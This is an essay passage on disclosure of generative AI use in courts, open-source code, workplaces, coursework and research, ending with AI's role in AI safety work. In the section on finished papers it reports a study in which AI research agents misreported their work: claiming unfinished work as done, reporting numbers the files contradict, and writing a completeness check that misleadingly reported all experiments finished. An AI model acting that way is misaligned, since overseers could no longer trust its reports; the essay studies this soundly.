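Judge Starr's 2023 order, which Courthouse News described as one of the first of its kind, applies to both lawyers and people who represent themselves. According to Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?*, the judge will strike any filing from a party who has not signed the certificate on generative AI use.

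In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule. Filers would have certified either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had reviewed whatever it generated (King & Spalding, *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024). If they misrepresented their AI use, the court could have sanctioned them and struck the document (Law360, *5th Circ. Eyes Barring AI Use, Mandating Accuracy Check*). The court dropped the plan in June 2024 after many lawyers objected that existing rules already covered false information. In its notice, the court warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse" for misconduct (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback*, 2024).

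The lawyers' objection is sound on accuracy, because citing an imaginary case breaks the rules wherever the citation came from. But it doesn't address how many filers used AI, which the court could have learned if the form had made them choose between the two statements.

Other judges went ahead with their own rules. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports more than 100 US judicial orders, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to disclosure requirements. The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks these orders but groups disclosure and verification under one heading, so it is hard to tell how many require disclosure.

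In 2026 several courts and states chose to require verification of court filings. New York's courts do not make lawyers disclose AI use, but lawyers must verify every citation and document that they did, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). In Florida, a lawyer's signature on a pleading now counts as a statement that the lawyer verified the legal authorities it cites, as the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* reports. Connecticut's judges threaten to end the cases of filers who do not verify AI output, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in Texas and from the State Bar of California.

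The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, announced its rule in November. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from January 2027 lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. Judges can strike a filing that breaks the rule, dismiss the appeal or impose costs. Henderson describes the rule as covering filings that use AI, but the certificate will serve as a declaration of AI use only if other filings don't need one.

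Some judges still want declarations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires every filing before one federal judge to state whether the drafters used generative AI, and everyone who helped to draft it must sign. This avoids two weaknesses of journal declarations, because drafters can't stay silent and nobody has to guess what a colleague did. A county court in Georgia began requiring AI disclaimers in October 2026, after AI had helped to draft motions in a murder case (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers*, 2026). In the United Kingdom, a judge told expert witnesses to be open about their AI use (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026). The case for disclosure is stronger for experts than for lawyers, because a court relies on an expert's own judgement,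 which can't be tested by looking up citations.

| Rule | What filers state | Does it reveal AI use? | Would an invented case prove the statement false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas | AI drafts nothing, or a person checks what it drafts | No | Usually |
| Colorado federal judge | Whether they used AI and, if so, that the citations are real | Yes | Yes, if they declared AI use; otherwise it only suggests that they hid it |
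| Tenth Circuit | A person verified every citation | Only if non-users are exempt | Yes |

A promise to check citations is therefore easier to enforce than a declaration of AI use, but much less useful as a record of AI use.

### Three or four declarations in 28,000 filings

Canada's Federal Court has asked for declarations since late 2023. Its updated notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires anyone who submits a document with AI-generated content to declare it in the first paragraph. The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* quotes Paul Crampton, the chief justice at the time, as saying that "only three or four" had a declaration.

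Four in 28,000 filings is 0.014%, hundreds of times lower than the declaration rates at the BMJ or JAMA Network journals. If AI had generated content in even 1% of the filings, 280 should have had a declaration, and the reporting rate would be 1.4%. "Three or four" sounds like an informal count, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

The threshold explains some of the missing declarations. The notice does not apply to AI that cannot create new content, such as voice recognition or document editing, according to Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI Generated Content*. It does apply to AI translations, and more than 24,000 of the 2024 filings concerned immigration, where parties probably often need documents translated.

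Crampton saw three possible explanations: lawyers were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it. Crampton told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the audience at legal conferences raise their hands when asked who uses AI. That makes the first explanation unlikely, although those who raise their hands may not use AI for court documents.

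The rule also gives lawyers a reason not to declare AI use. Crampton explained that the rule is meant to let the other side pay closer attention to citations and evidence. A lawyer who declares AI use therefore invites closer scrutiny of the client's case. By comparison, authors who declare AI use to a journal risk only a vague loss of esteem.

The penalty for not declaring AI use has been small. In June 2025 an associate judge of the court ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for undeclared use, which came to light through two invented citations. Crampton warned that larger awards and contempt proceedings could follow. In another case, described by Canadian Lawyer, Associate Judge Kathleen Ring concluded that a litigant named Arora must have used generative AI because nothing else could explain the non-existent cases in his submissions. Invented citations revealed the AI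 use in both cases, so a lawyer who used AI and removed them would have run almost no risk of being caught.

### Filings with invented citations

The largest collection of such failures is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who teaches legal data analysis. It lists legal decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

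There appears to be no published count of how many of these filings came from courts with a declaration rule, or of how many carried a declaration. Charlotin's database records the party, the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not whether a rule applied or a declaration was made. A researcher could match the cases to the judges' orders by court and date and then read the filings. This would be slow and costly in the United States, where individual judges set many of the rules and the federal records system charges by the page.

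Individual cases show that declaration rules do not always prevent such filings. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found that AI use in a series of filings, including a request for sanctions, had broken both Rule 11, the general federal rule on lawyers' duty to check what they sign, and the court's own guidelines on AI disclosure. The database contains only failures, so a lawyer who declared AI use and checked every citation would never appear in it. Even a full count of failures could not show how often lawyers obey the rules.

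An invented citation is also imperfect evidence of AI use. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites a court's discussion of a made-up citation in 2009, and the paper's checking software found more than ten human citation errors in briefs written before 2022. Still, invented cases used to be rare, so a judge who finds several in one filing has good reason to suspect AI.

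Liu and colleagues found that people who represent themselves account for a growing share of these cases each year. Many of them do not know that AI can invent cases, and they lack the commercial databases that lawyers use to check. Some may never have heard of the disclosure rule, so their failure to declare is weak evidence of dishonesty. Lawyers can also overlook AI when it is built into a familiar product. In tests cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, AI tools in commercial legal research services gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

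The number of new cases may have started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI models. Some of the fall could come from delays in adding cases. Based on Charlotin's totals, the database now includes about 1,630 cases from before mid-May 2026, if cases arrived evenly through the second quarter. On May 17 it listed only 1,455, which suggests that about 175 were added later. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as more cases are added.

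Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic about the models. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The tests stop in late 2025, so they don't contradict an improvement in 2026.

If the models have improved, courts will find undeclared AI use harder to notice, because invented cases are usually what gives it away.

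Concealment can lead to severe penalties when it fails. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers stood by at least six invented cases and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's entry, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that another New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions in February 2026 after a lawyer had repeatedly submitted false citations. These judges punished the false citations and the refusal to correct them. The judge in the 2026 case stressed that she did not oppose using AI for research and writing.

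### Labels on code

AI-generated code has no equivalent of the invented cases that can reveal AI use in court filings. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes such code as virtually impossible to distinguish from human-written code. A bug does not show whether its author used AI, because people write bugs too.

Linux kernel developers who add the "Assisted-by" label to disclose AI help must also add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying their right to contribute the code. An AI agent may not add this line for them. The project therefore records AI use separately from who is accountable for the code. Its maintainers have no independent way to find AI-assisted changes that lack the label.

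Other projects use "Co-authored-by", a line that programmers originally added to credit human collaborators. Some coding tools insert it automatically. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has by default added a line naming Claude to the commits it makes, though users can turn this off. Automatic labels should produce a much higher reporting rate than a form would, because developers don't have to remember or choose to declare anything.

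A missing label can also have several causes. The developer may have used no AI, turned off the setting that adds the label, or pasted in code from a chatbot in a browser, which adds no label. The project may also have merged several commits into one and discarded the messages that contained the labels. The declaration rate can therefore change when developers switch tools, even if they use AI just as much.

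In an invented example, a project receives 1,000 commits a year, 600 of them AI-assisted. Automatic labels survive on 90% of the commits made with a tool that adds them, and developers label 10% of the other AI-assisted commits by hand.

| | Commits with an automatic labeller | Other AI commits | Labelled | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 200 | 380 | 63% |
| Second year, after half the users of the labelling tool switch | 200 | 400 | 220 | 37% |

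Developers had only switched software, but a count of labels alone would suggest that AI use had fallen by over 40%. Automatic labels can also overstate AI's contribution, because a tool may add the same label whether it wrote the entire commit or only the commit message.

Research on "self-admitted" AI use examines the labels and comments in which developers disclose it. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* sorted 1,292 mentions into 32 tasks, 10 types of content and 11 purposes. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) extended an earlier study of ChatGPT with another 728 commits, issues and requests to merge code, and added 933 that mentioned GitHub Copilot. These studies describe what developers say they use AI for. They can't show what share of AI users disclose their use, because they include only those who did. Developers may also mention AI mainly when its contribution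 seems notable.

Under-declaration can also distort conclusions about AI's effects. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* examined 151 projects with self-admitted AI use and found no general increase in code churn, a measure of how much code developers rewrite or delete. This kind of before-and-after comparison depends on knowing when each project started using AI. If developers had used it before anyone mentioned it, the "before" period would include AI-assisted code, and any increase would look smaller than it was.

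### Hidden use at work

Many employees have no form on which to declare AI use, so evidence from workplaces comes mostly from surveys. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to its headline result, 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own.

That wording covers two kinds of behaviour. Someone who never mentions using a chatbot to summarise a meeting is hiding AI use in a weak sense, while someone who submits a chatbot's report under their own name is doing something more serious. The figure is also a share of people, not of work, so an employee who hid AI use once counts the same as one who hides it daily. Staying silent is not necessarily a breach either, because an employer may never have asked. The figure could also be too low, since some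 people who hide AI use from their managers will also hide it from a survey, and the experiments on trust suggest they have reason to.

The consulting firm Deloitte Australia wrote a review of a welfare compliance system for the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. After the review was published in 2025, a University of Sydney academic noticed references to research that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which acknowledged for the first time that the team had used a generative AI model, and refunded part of the fee.

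The acknowledgement of AI use came only after an outsider found the errors, which the government department had missed when it accepted and published the report. If the references had been real, readers would probably never have learned that AI was involved. The case shows that a paying client may not check a report, though it can't show how many other consulting reports fail to disclose AI use.

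### A declaration that most students left blank

The King's Business School study measured non-compliance more directly than any of this evidence. Coursework declarations were compulsory, so Gonsalves could count the students who left theirs blank (74%) without relying on AI detectors or students' admissions.

The study does not report what share of AI users declared their use. At most 26% of students declared any, so if 60% had used AI, at most 43% of users declared it. The share would be lower if some of the completed forms said the student had used no AI. Besides peer influence, the interviews pointed to fear of academic consequences, unclear guidance and uneven enforcement. A student could therefore have left the form blank to hide AI use or because nobody seemed to mind blank forms.

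### Who checks, and what it costs to be caught

| Setting | Who might notice undeclared AI use | Cost of a false or missing declaration | Do errors expose AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Opponents and judges who look up citations | From $100 to the loss of the case, usually only when citations are false | Often, if AI invents a case |
| Open-source software | Maintainers reviewing the code | Rejection of the change or loss of trust | Rarely |
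| Workplaces | Managers, clients and outside readers | Depends on the employer; part of the fee for Deloitte | Sometimes, if someone checks the references |
| Coursework | Markers | Uncertain, with uneven enforcement at King's | Sometimes, but a student's own mistakes look similar |

Courts have the strongest checks because each side has a reason to look for faults in the other's filings. No opponent was checking Deloitte's work for its client, and none checks a student's. Yet the declaration rate in the Federal Court of Canada was far lower than among the King's students, of whom at most 26% declared. Opponents look for bad citations rather than signs of AI, so their scrutiny gives lawyers a strong reason to check their work but only a weak reason to declare AI use.

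Software projects have the weakest checks on whether a declaration is true, but automatic labels partly make up for that. A developer whose tool adds labels has to turn them off to hide AI use, while a lawyer or student can just not declare it.

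## Records that do not depend on the author's declaration

Automatic commit labels record AI use without a declaration from the developer. Papers have no equivalent, but there are other ways to check, improve or replace what authors write on a form.

| Source | What it records | Who holds it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept during the work | Prompts, drafts, code changes and decisions | The research team | Time, storage and exposure of private material |
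| Guided declaration | What the author remembers when a form asks | The journal and its readers | Five to ten minutes per paper |
| Vendor reports | Use of one company's models | The AI company | Loss of privacy, and the work of matching accounts to papers |
| Random audits | Whether a sample of declarations is accurate | The journal or conference | Staff time, and some wrong accusations |
| Indirect questioning | The share of a group that used or hid AI | The survey team | Thousands of respondents |

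### Records kept during the work

Authors who fill in a declaration at submission have to remember months of work. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, cite an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people came up with ideas and wrote alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was their own, especially after mixed work.

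Declarations also leave out the decisions made while using AI. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers that used LLMs. Authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which of its suggestions they had rejected.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record of the choices that AI shaped, including what to study. Suppose a biologist asks a model for ten genes worth investigating and picks the third. A declaration might mention only that AI helped with ideas, whereas a decision record could list all ten genes and the reason for the choice, so other scientists could see whether an obvious candidate was missing. Trattner's article, published in *PLOS Biology* on December 3, 2026, does not test whether researchers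 would keep such records.

Some projects record much more. *TRACE* (2026) describes TRACE-OS, a system for research with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. TRACE-OS keeps the researcher's requests word for word, and the agent notes what it proposed, what it chose and why, and how it checked the result. Git, a version-control program, stores these notes with the model's name. The autonomous agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) saved every request to a model, with the response and its cost, and committed its plans before running the experiments that used them.

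*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) tried a similar record on a live project. The project's pre-registered test failed, and its stopping rule then halted the work, a result that went against the people running it. The record preserved a failure that might never have reached a published paper. Its developers do not claim that such records improve research.

The publisher Frontiers recommends that authors who use an ordinary chatbot keep a log of prompts, model versions and dates. Its guidance, *Stay traceable*, includes a prompt for having the chatbot write the log entry at the end of a session. A saved transcript would be safer, because the chatbot's summary could leave things out.

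The author holds all these records, which weakens them as evidence. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can show that nobody has altered the file since someone else received the code. But it can't reveal an unlogged conversation in another browser window. Version histories of the kind NeurIPS requested can show whether a page grew over several days or arrived in a single paste, but an author could retype AI text instead of pasting it.

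### How much a finished paper reveals

Without such records, a reader has only the paper. Lee, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere had nine AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). An author of each original paper proposed the follow-up's direction and set the conditions for success. The agents submitted 135 papers with their code and logs, and an AI judge graded each submission four times.

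None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not.

The judge found these problems by comparing the papers with the files behind them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the same judgements, describes one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Both false statements would look ordinary to a reader without the logs, so the count of 114 does not show how many failures a reader of the paper alone would have caught.

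A reader can often tell from a paper whether it answers its question, but is much less likely to be able to tell whether the authors did the work as described. Original authors each read three of the AI papers, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 individual numbers from 18 submissions and found 53 results that the files did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but described something else, or about four in five after adjusting for how the numbers were sampled. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources a quantum computation needs, but in the files 1.57 was a time in seconds. A check that only searched the files for each reported number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones.

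Their software for matching numbers to the right experiment was correct for 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound. Such a tool can confirm that a number has a source, but a missing certification is no basis for an accusation.

The overall verdicts also depend on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, a second AI judge passed 12 on integrity, while the original passed six. The count of 114 is therefore imprecise, though even the more lenient judge failed most of the sample.

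The study also shows that process records can be missing or misleading. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan or a log of each run, although the instructions had asked for them. One agent wrote a program to check that all its experiments had finished, and the program reported 41 out of 41. It had copied its list from the program that launched the experiments, which had omitted four planned ones. The log was genuine, but anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that all the planned experiments had finished.

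Checking records is difficult too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' software did not finish on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large. A paper by several people using different tools would probably have smaller files, but they would be scattered across accounts and computers.

*Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, an analysis of preprints from the biology server bioRxiv, found that an AI declaration did not reliably indicate that the authors had shared their code or data, even when it named the tool and its purpose. Journals that want papers that readers can check would have to require code and data separately.

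### A form that prompts the author

DAISY, an online form that Ahmetoglu and colleagues developed, relies less on the author's memory but still depends on the author's honesty. It asks how much AI helped with each of six activities, such as brainstorming, coding and proofreading, then produces a statement that the author can edit.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested DAISY with 31 researchers, who each chose a paper they had helped to write. Participants first wrote a declaration unaided and then made one with the tool. The study team checked the declarations for six elements drawn from publishers' policies.

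| Element | Unaided | With DAISY, before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% |
| Extent of the AI use | 13% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |

With the form, the average number of elements in a statement rose from 1.9 to 4.4. Some improvement was inevitable because the form asks for each element. Everyone also wrote the unaided statement first, so practice may have helped. But the instructions for the unaided statement already told participants to include every element except the extent, and most still left out the version, the location and the statement of responsibility. So clearer instructions alone may achieve less than a form with a separate question for each element.

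A more complete declaration is not necessarily more accurate. One participant's unaided declaration mentioned only grammar edits with GPT-4o. With DAISY, the same author also declared that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables, so the first version had apparently left out the more important uses. But the AI tool named also changed from GPT-4o to ChatGPT 5.2, which was the example shown on the form. The author may have corrected a mistake or copied the example, and there were no usage logs to check which. Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest comparing DAISY statements with such logs.

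The form seems most useful for authors who don't realise they have something to declare. One participant saw no need for a declaration, then reconsidered after thinking about translation tools and grammar checkers. The study can't show whether DAISY would help with authors who would rather not declare their AI use, because the participants were volunteers and no journal was going to judge their papers.

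### Reports from AI vendors

AI companies hold information about how customers use their products, and a law could make them report it, as US law makes drug companies report payments to doctors in the Open Payments database. But a drug company knows which doctor it paid and how much, while an AI company sees prompts and usually doesn't know which paper they contributed to.

A reporting duty would need at least four things:

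- Researchers would have to link their accounts to a permanent identifier, including any accounts they use privately.
- Someone would have to connect the use to a paper. If authors labelled their own sessions, the record would depend on them again. If the vendor reported only monthly totals, nobody could tell which of an author's papers they belonged to.
- The rule would need a threshold, and the amount of text processed would be a poor one.
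- Researchers would need a way to dispute errors, such as use by a student who shared the account.

The duty would also conflict with measures that protect confidential material. Prompts can contain patient data, unpublished results or a manuscript under review. The participant whose DAISY statement grew so much had declared turning off data retention as a safeguard. A vendor cannot report data it has not kept, so the law would have to restrict a setting that careful researchers have good reason to use. Even a report without prompts could reveal when a laboratory had started a new project.

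The register would also be incomplete. Three of the nine agents in Lee and colleagues' study used open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without sending prompts to the developer. Authors could avoid the register by switching to such a model. Vendors would have a commercial reason to resist, because they would be reporting on their paying customers.

A voluntary certificate would be less intrusive. An author could ask the vendor for a signed summary of the dates, models and amount of use during a project, without the prompts, and send it to an editor who had questions. The certificate would be good evidence of heavy AI use but poor evidence against it, because the author might have another account.

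### Random audits

A journal could instead select some papers at random and ask their authors for drafts, logs and version histories. None of the conferences discussed so far did this. NeurIPS chose which authors to question mainly by detector score, and ICML marked every paper. Random selection covers AI use that leaves no trace in the prose, and it doesn't single out people whose style resembles a chatbot's.

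Let a be the chance of an audit and d the chance that an audit uncovers undeclared use. The chance of being caught is then a·d. As before, S is the loss from being caught, B the benefit of openness and C the cost of admitting AI use. An author who weighs only these things will declare if

a·d·S + B > C, or a > (C − B) / (d·S).

With the earlier illustrative values of 10 for C and 2 for B, the journal would have to audit at least this share of papers:

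| Loss if caught (S) | Audits uncover 80% of undeclared use | Audits uncover 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 5% |

A severe penalty lets a journal audit fewer papers, but it also makes each wrong accusation more harmful. An author's chance of being audited grows over a career. If a journal audits 5% of papers, an author who submits ten has a 40% chance of at least one audit.

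However, catching violators has little effect without a real penalty. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful and reports that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. The penalty, S in the formula, was therefore close to zero, so catching more of them would have made little difference.

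Audits can also measure the reporting rate. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 papers involved AI but only 48 declared it. If the journal audited 100 of the 952 papers without a declaration, about 58 would involve AI. If audits detect 80% of undeclared use and wrongly flag 2% of papers that did not involve AI, they would flag about 47 papers, about one of them by mistake.

Correcting for both errors gives (0.47 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 58% as the estimated share of undeclared papers that used AI, which implies a reporting rate of 8%. With only 100 audits, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 10%. This would be a much better estimate than those for medical journals, provided the journal knew its audits' error rates. It could measure these by running the same audit on papers whose history it already knew.

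### Estimating hidden use with a list

People who won't admit something even in an anonymous survey may still include it in a total. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I applied for a grant last year" and "I changed jobs last year". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I left out AI use that a journal required me to declare". Respondents report how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

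Suppose each group has 1,000 researchers, and the first reports an average of 1.9 true statements while the second reports 2.2. Random assignment makes the groups alike on the harmless statements, so the difference of 0.3 comes from the sensitive one. This means about 30% of researchers have left AI use out of a declaration, though nobody knows which ones.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 39%. Narrowing it to three percentage points either way would take about 17,000 respondents. Asking the original 2,000 directly would give a margin of less than three points, but it would miss everyone who lied.

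Comparing direct questions with a list experiment would show how much people hide. Ans and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted to having used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but would be willing to. If a list experiment with the same wording and similar researchers put the share who had done so at 30%, direct questions would be missing more than two-fifths of them.

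A list experiment works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others. Anyone for whom all five statements are true must answer "five", which reveals their AI use, so the harmless statements should rarely all apply to one person. The method can't detect AI use that people have forgotten or believe is exempt. It also estimates a rate for a group and can't show whether a particular paper involved AI, so an editor could use it to judge how well a disclosure rule works but not to enforce the rule.

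### The case against more records

Record-keeping takes time, and the burden falls mostly on people who comply. Systems such as TRACE-OS have the agent write the record instead, but the missing files in Lee and colleagues' study suggest that agents need checking too.

Logs can also turn into surveillance. In the sessions that shaped DAISY, some academics proposed logging AI use automatically, while one wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space". Ahmetoglu and colleagues think automatic logging suits settings with strong transparency requirements or institutional support. As a compromise, authors could keep the logs and open them only when someone questions the work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* makes the related argument that disclosure leaves a documented record for an investigation and supports due process. Such a record would most help an author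 whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

A more basic objection is that records of AI use don't show whether authors can defend their claims. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that responsible authors need "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the paper. Even a complete log can't establish this, because an author could log every prompt without understanding any of the results. Nor does a missing log show that an author lacks this ability.

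Mirończuk therefore looks at how authors use a model's output. Asking it for possible references is routine if the author assesses every source independently and doesn't treat the list as complete. It becomes "cognitive delegation" when the model's list determines which sources count. Such delegation is permissible, but the author must evaluate the result in a way that fits the task. A log would show the same request in both cases.

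Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* rejects the comparison between AI declarations and conflict-of-interest declarations, because giving a task to AI is a methodological decision. It argues that researchers should have to explain why they trust a system they can't inspect. This supports recording their reasons as well as their AI use, which a decision record could do.

Kretschmer's experience at SODA is the best argument against replacing disclosure with responsibility. Of 42 papers to review, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and not noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another was submitted to see whether an AI-written paper could get past the reviewers, and its authors admitted that they had never read it. They had no grounds for any of its claims, but the reviewers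 learned this only after they had assessed it.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and authors to treat it as part of the research. The essay opens with an example disclosure that names the model, lists four uses (including a search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography), and states that a human wrote all the text. Such detail would help reviewers decide where to look, though people who submit unread papers as an experiment are unlikely to provide it. Kretschmer doesn't expect disclosure to solve the problem on its own.

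Mirończuk doesn't oppose documentation either, and wants researchers to document AI that generates analysis code or synthetic data. Warrant and documentation serve different purposes. An editor who wants to know whether authors can answer for a proof could learn more from questioning them for half an hour than from reading a thousand logged prompts. But if a model found the proof and the authors then mastered every step, they would pass the interview, and only a record of the work would show what the model had contributed.

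## Tracking AI's part in AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. They increasingly use the same kinds of systems in this work, so a record of what AI did matters more in their field than in most.

### Why anyone needs the record

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If people were no longer involved, AI could improve faster than anyone could check it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Regularly measuring how much research AI does would give some warning that this was close to happening.

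Companies also publish test results as evidence that a model is safe to release. An AI model may have written the test questions, run the test and graded the answers, and a grader closely related to the model under test could miss faults they share. Readers who don't know that a model did the grading will trust the result too much. AI's part in this work is likely to grow, since OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher to work on safety too (*Research acceleration*, September 2026).

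Several studies can also share one mistake. Suppose ten studies find that a model is honest, and each has a 10% chance of having missed the same flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is one in ten billion. If all ten used the same AI grader, and the error comes from the grader, the chance is close to 10%.

The details readers need from the record depend on how they use it. They need an estimate of how much of the work AI did to track automation, and they need to know which task it did to judge safety evidence. To find errors common to work that used the same model, they need the model's name and version, which the Linux kernel's shortened "LLM" label no longer includes.

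### Which rules apply

Safety papers at conferences fall under the same rules as other papers. Mohapatra and Pruthi's declaration rates for ICLR and EMNLP cover all machine learning or language technology papers, not safety papers alone. ICLR submissions are public, so a researcher could count the statements in safety papers separately. However, nearly all the 2026 statements mention editing, the AI use that matters least for any of the purposes above.

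Much safety research appears first, or only, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers post work without formal peer review. The first version of LessWrong's policy on AI writing, from March 2025, let authors use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. Authors were supposed to put text written by a model in a collapsible section. The policy was mainly about quality, and an author could follow it without disclosing AI help that wasn't visible in the post. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so they raise the same problem.

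Outsiders know only what AI companies choose to publish about AI's part in their internal research. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required" to track publicly how far they have automated AI research, and promised to keep publishing without such a requirement. The accord AI companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check a company's figures on AI's role in research, but neither of those commitments obliges the company to publish them.

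### What the companies count

The company figures mostly come from usage logs and AI models that classify logged work, not from declarations. A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in November. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is how much AI research AI performs. The figures below are as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

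| Figure | Latest value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents, at list prices | $2,400 a day in October | Wasted runs count as much as useful ones |
| Time that agents run at OpenAI | 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day | A slow agent appears to do more work |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | Researchers choose which tasks to delegate |
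| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | Claude supplied some of the ratings |

Usage logs show how heavily researchers use AI, but they are poor evidence of how much research AI does. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, roughly four times as much as two months earlier, but this does not show that research went four times as fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output from the company's tools, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that models process), grew more than fiftyfold between November 2025 and June 2026.

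Counting tokens also hides the decisions that matter most. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, but a suggestion about what to study next might take thirty words, while the code to test it takes thousands. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found from the logs of 1,819 academic scientists that they often ask AI to suggest what to investigate.

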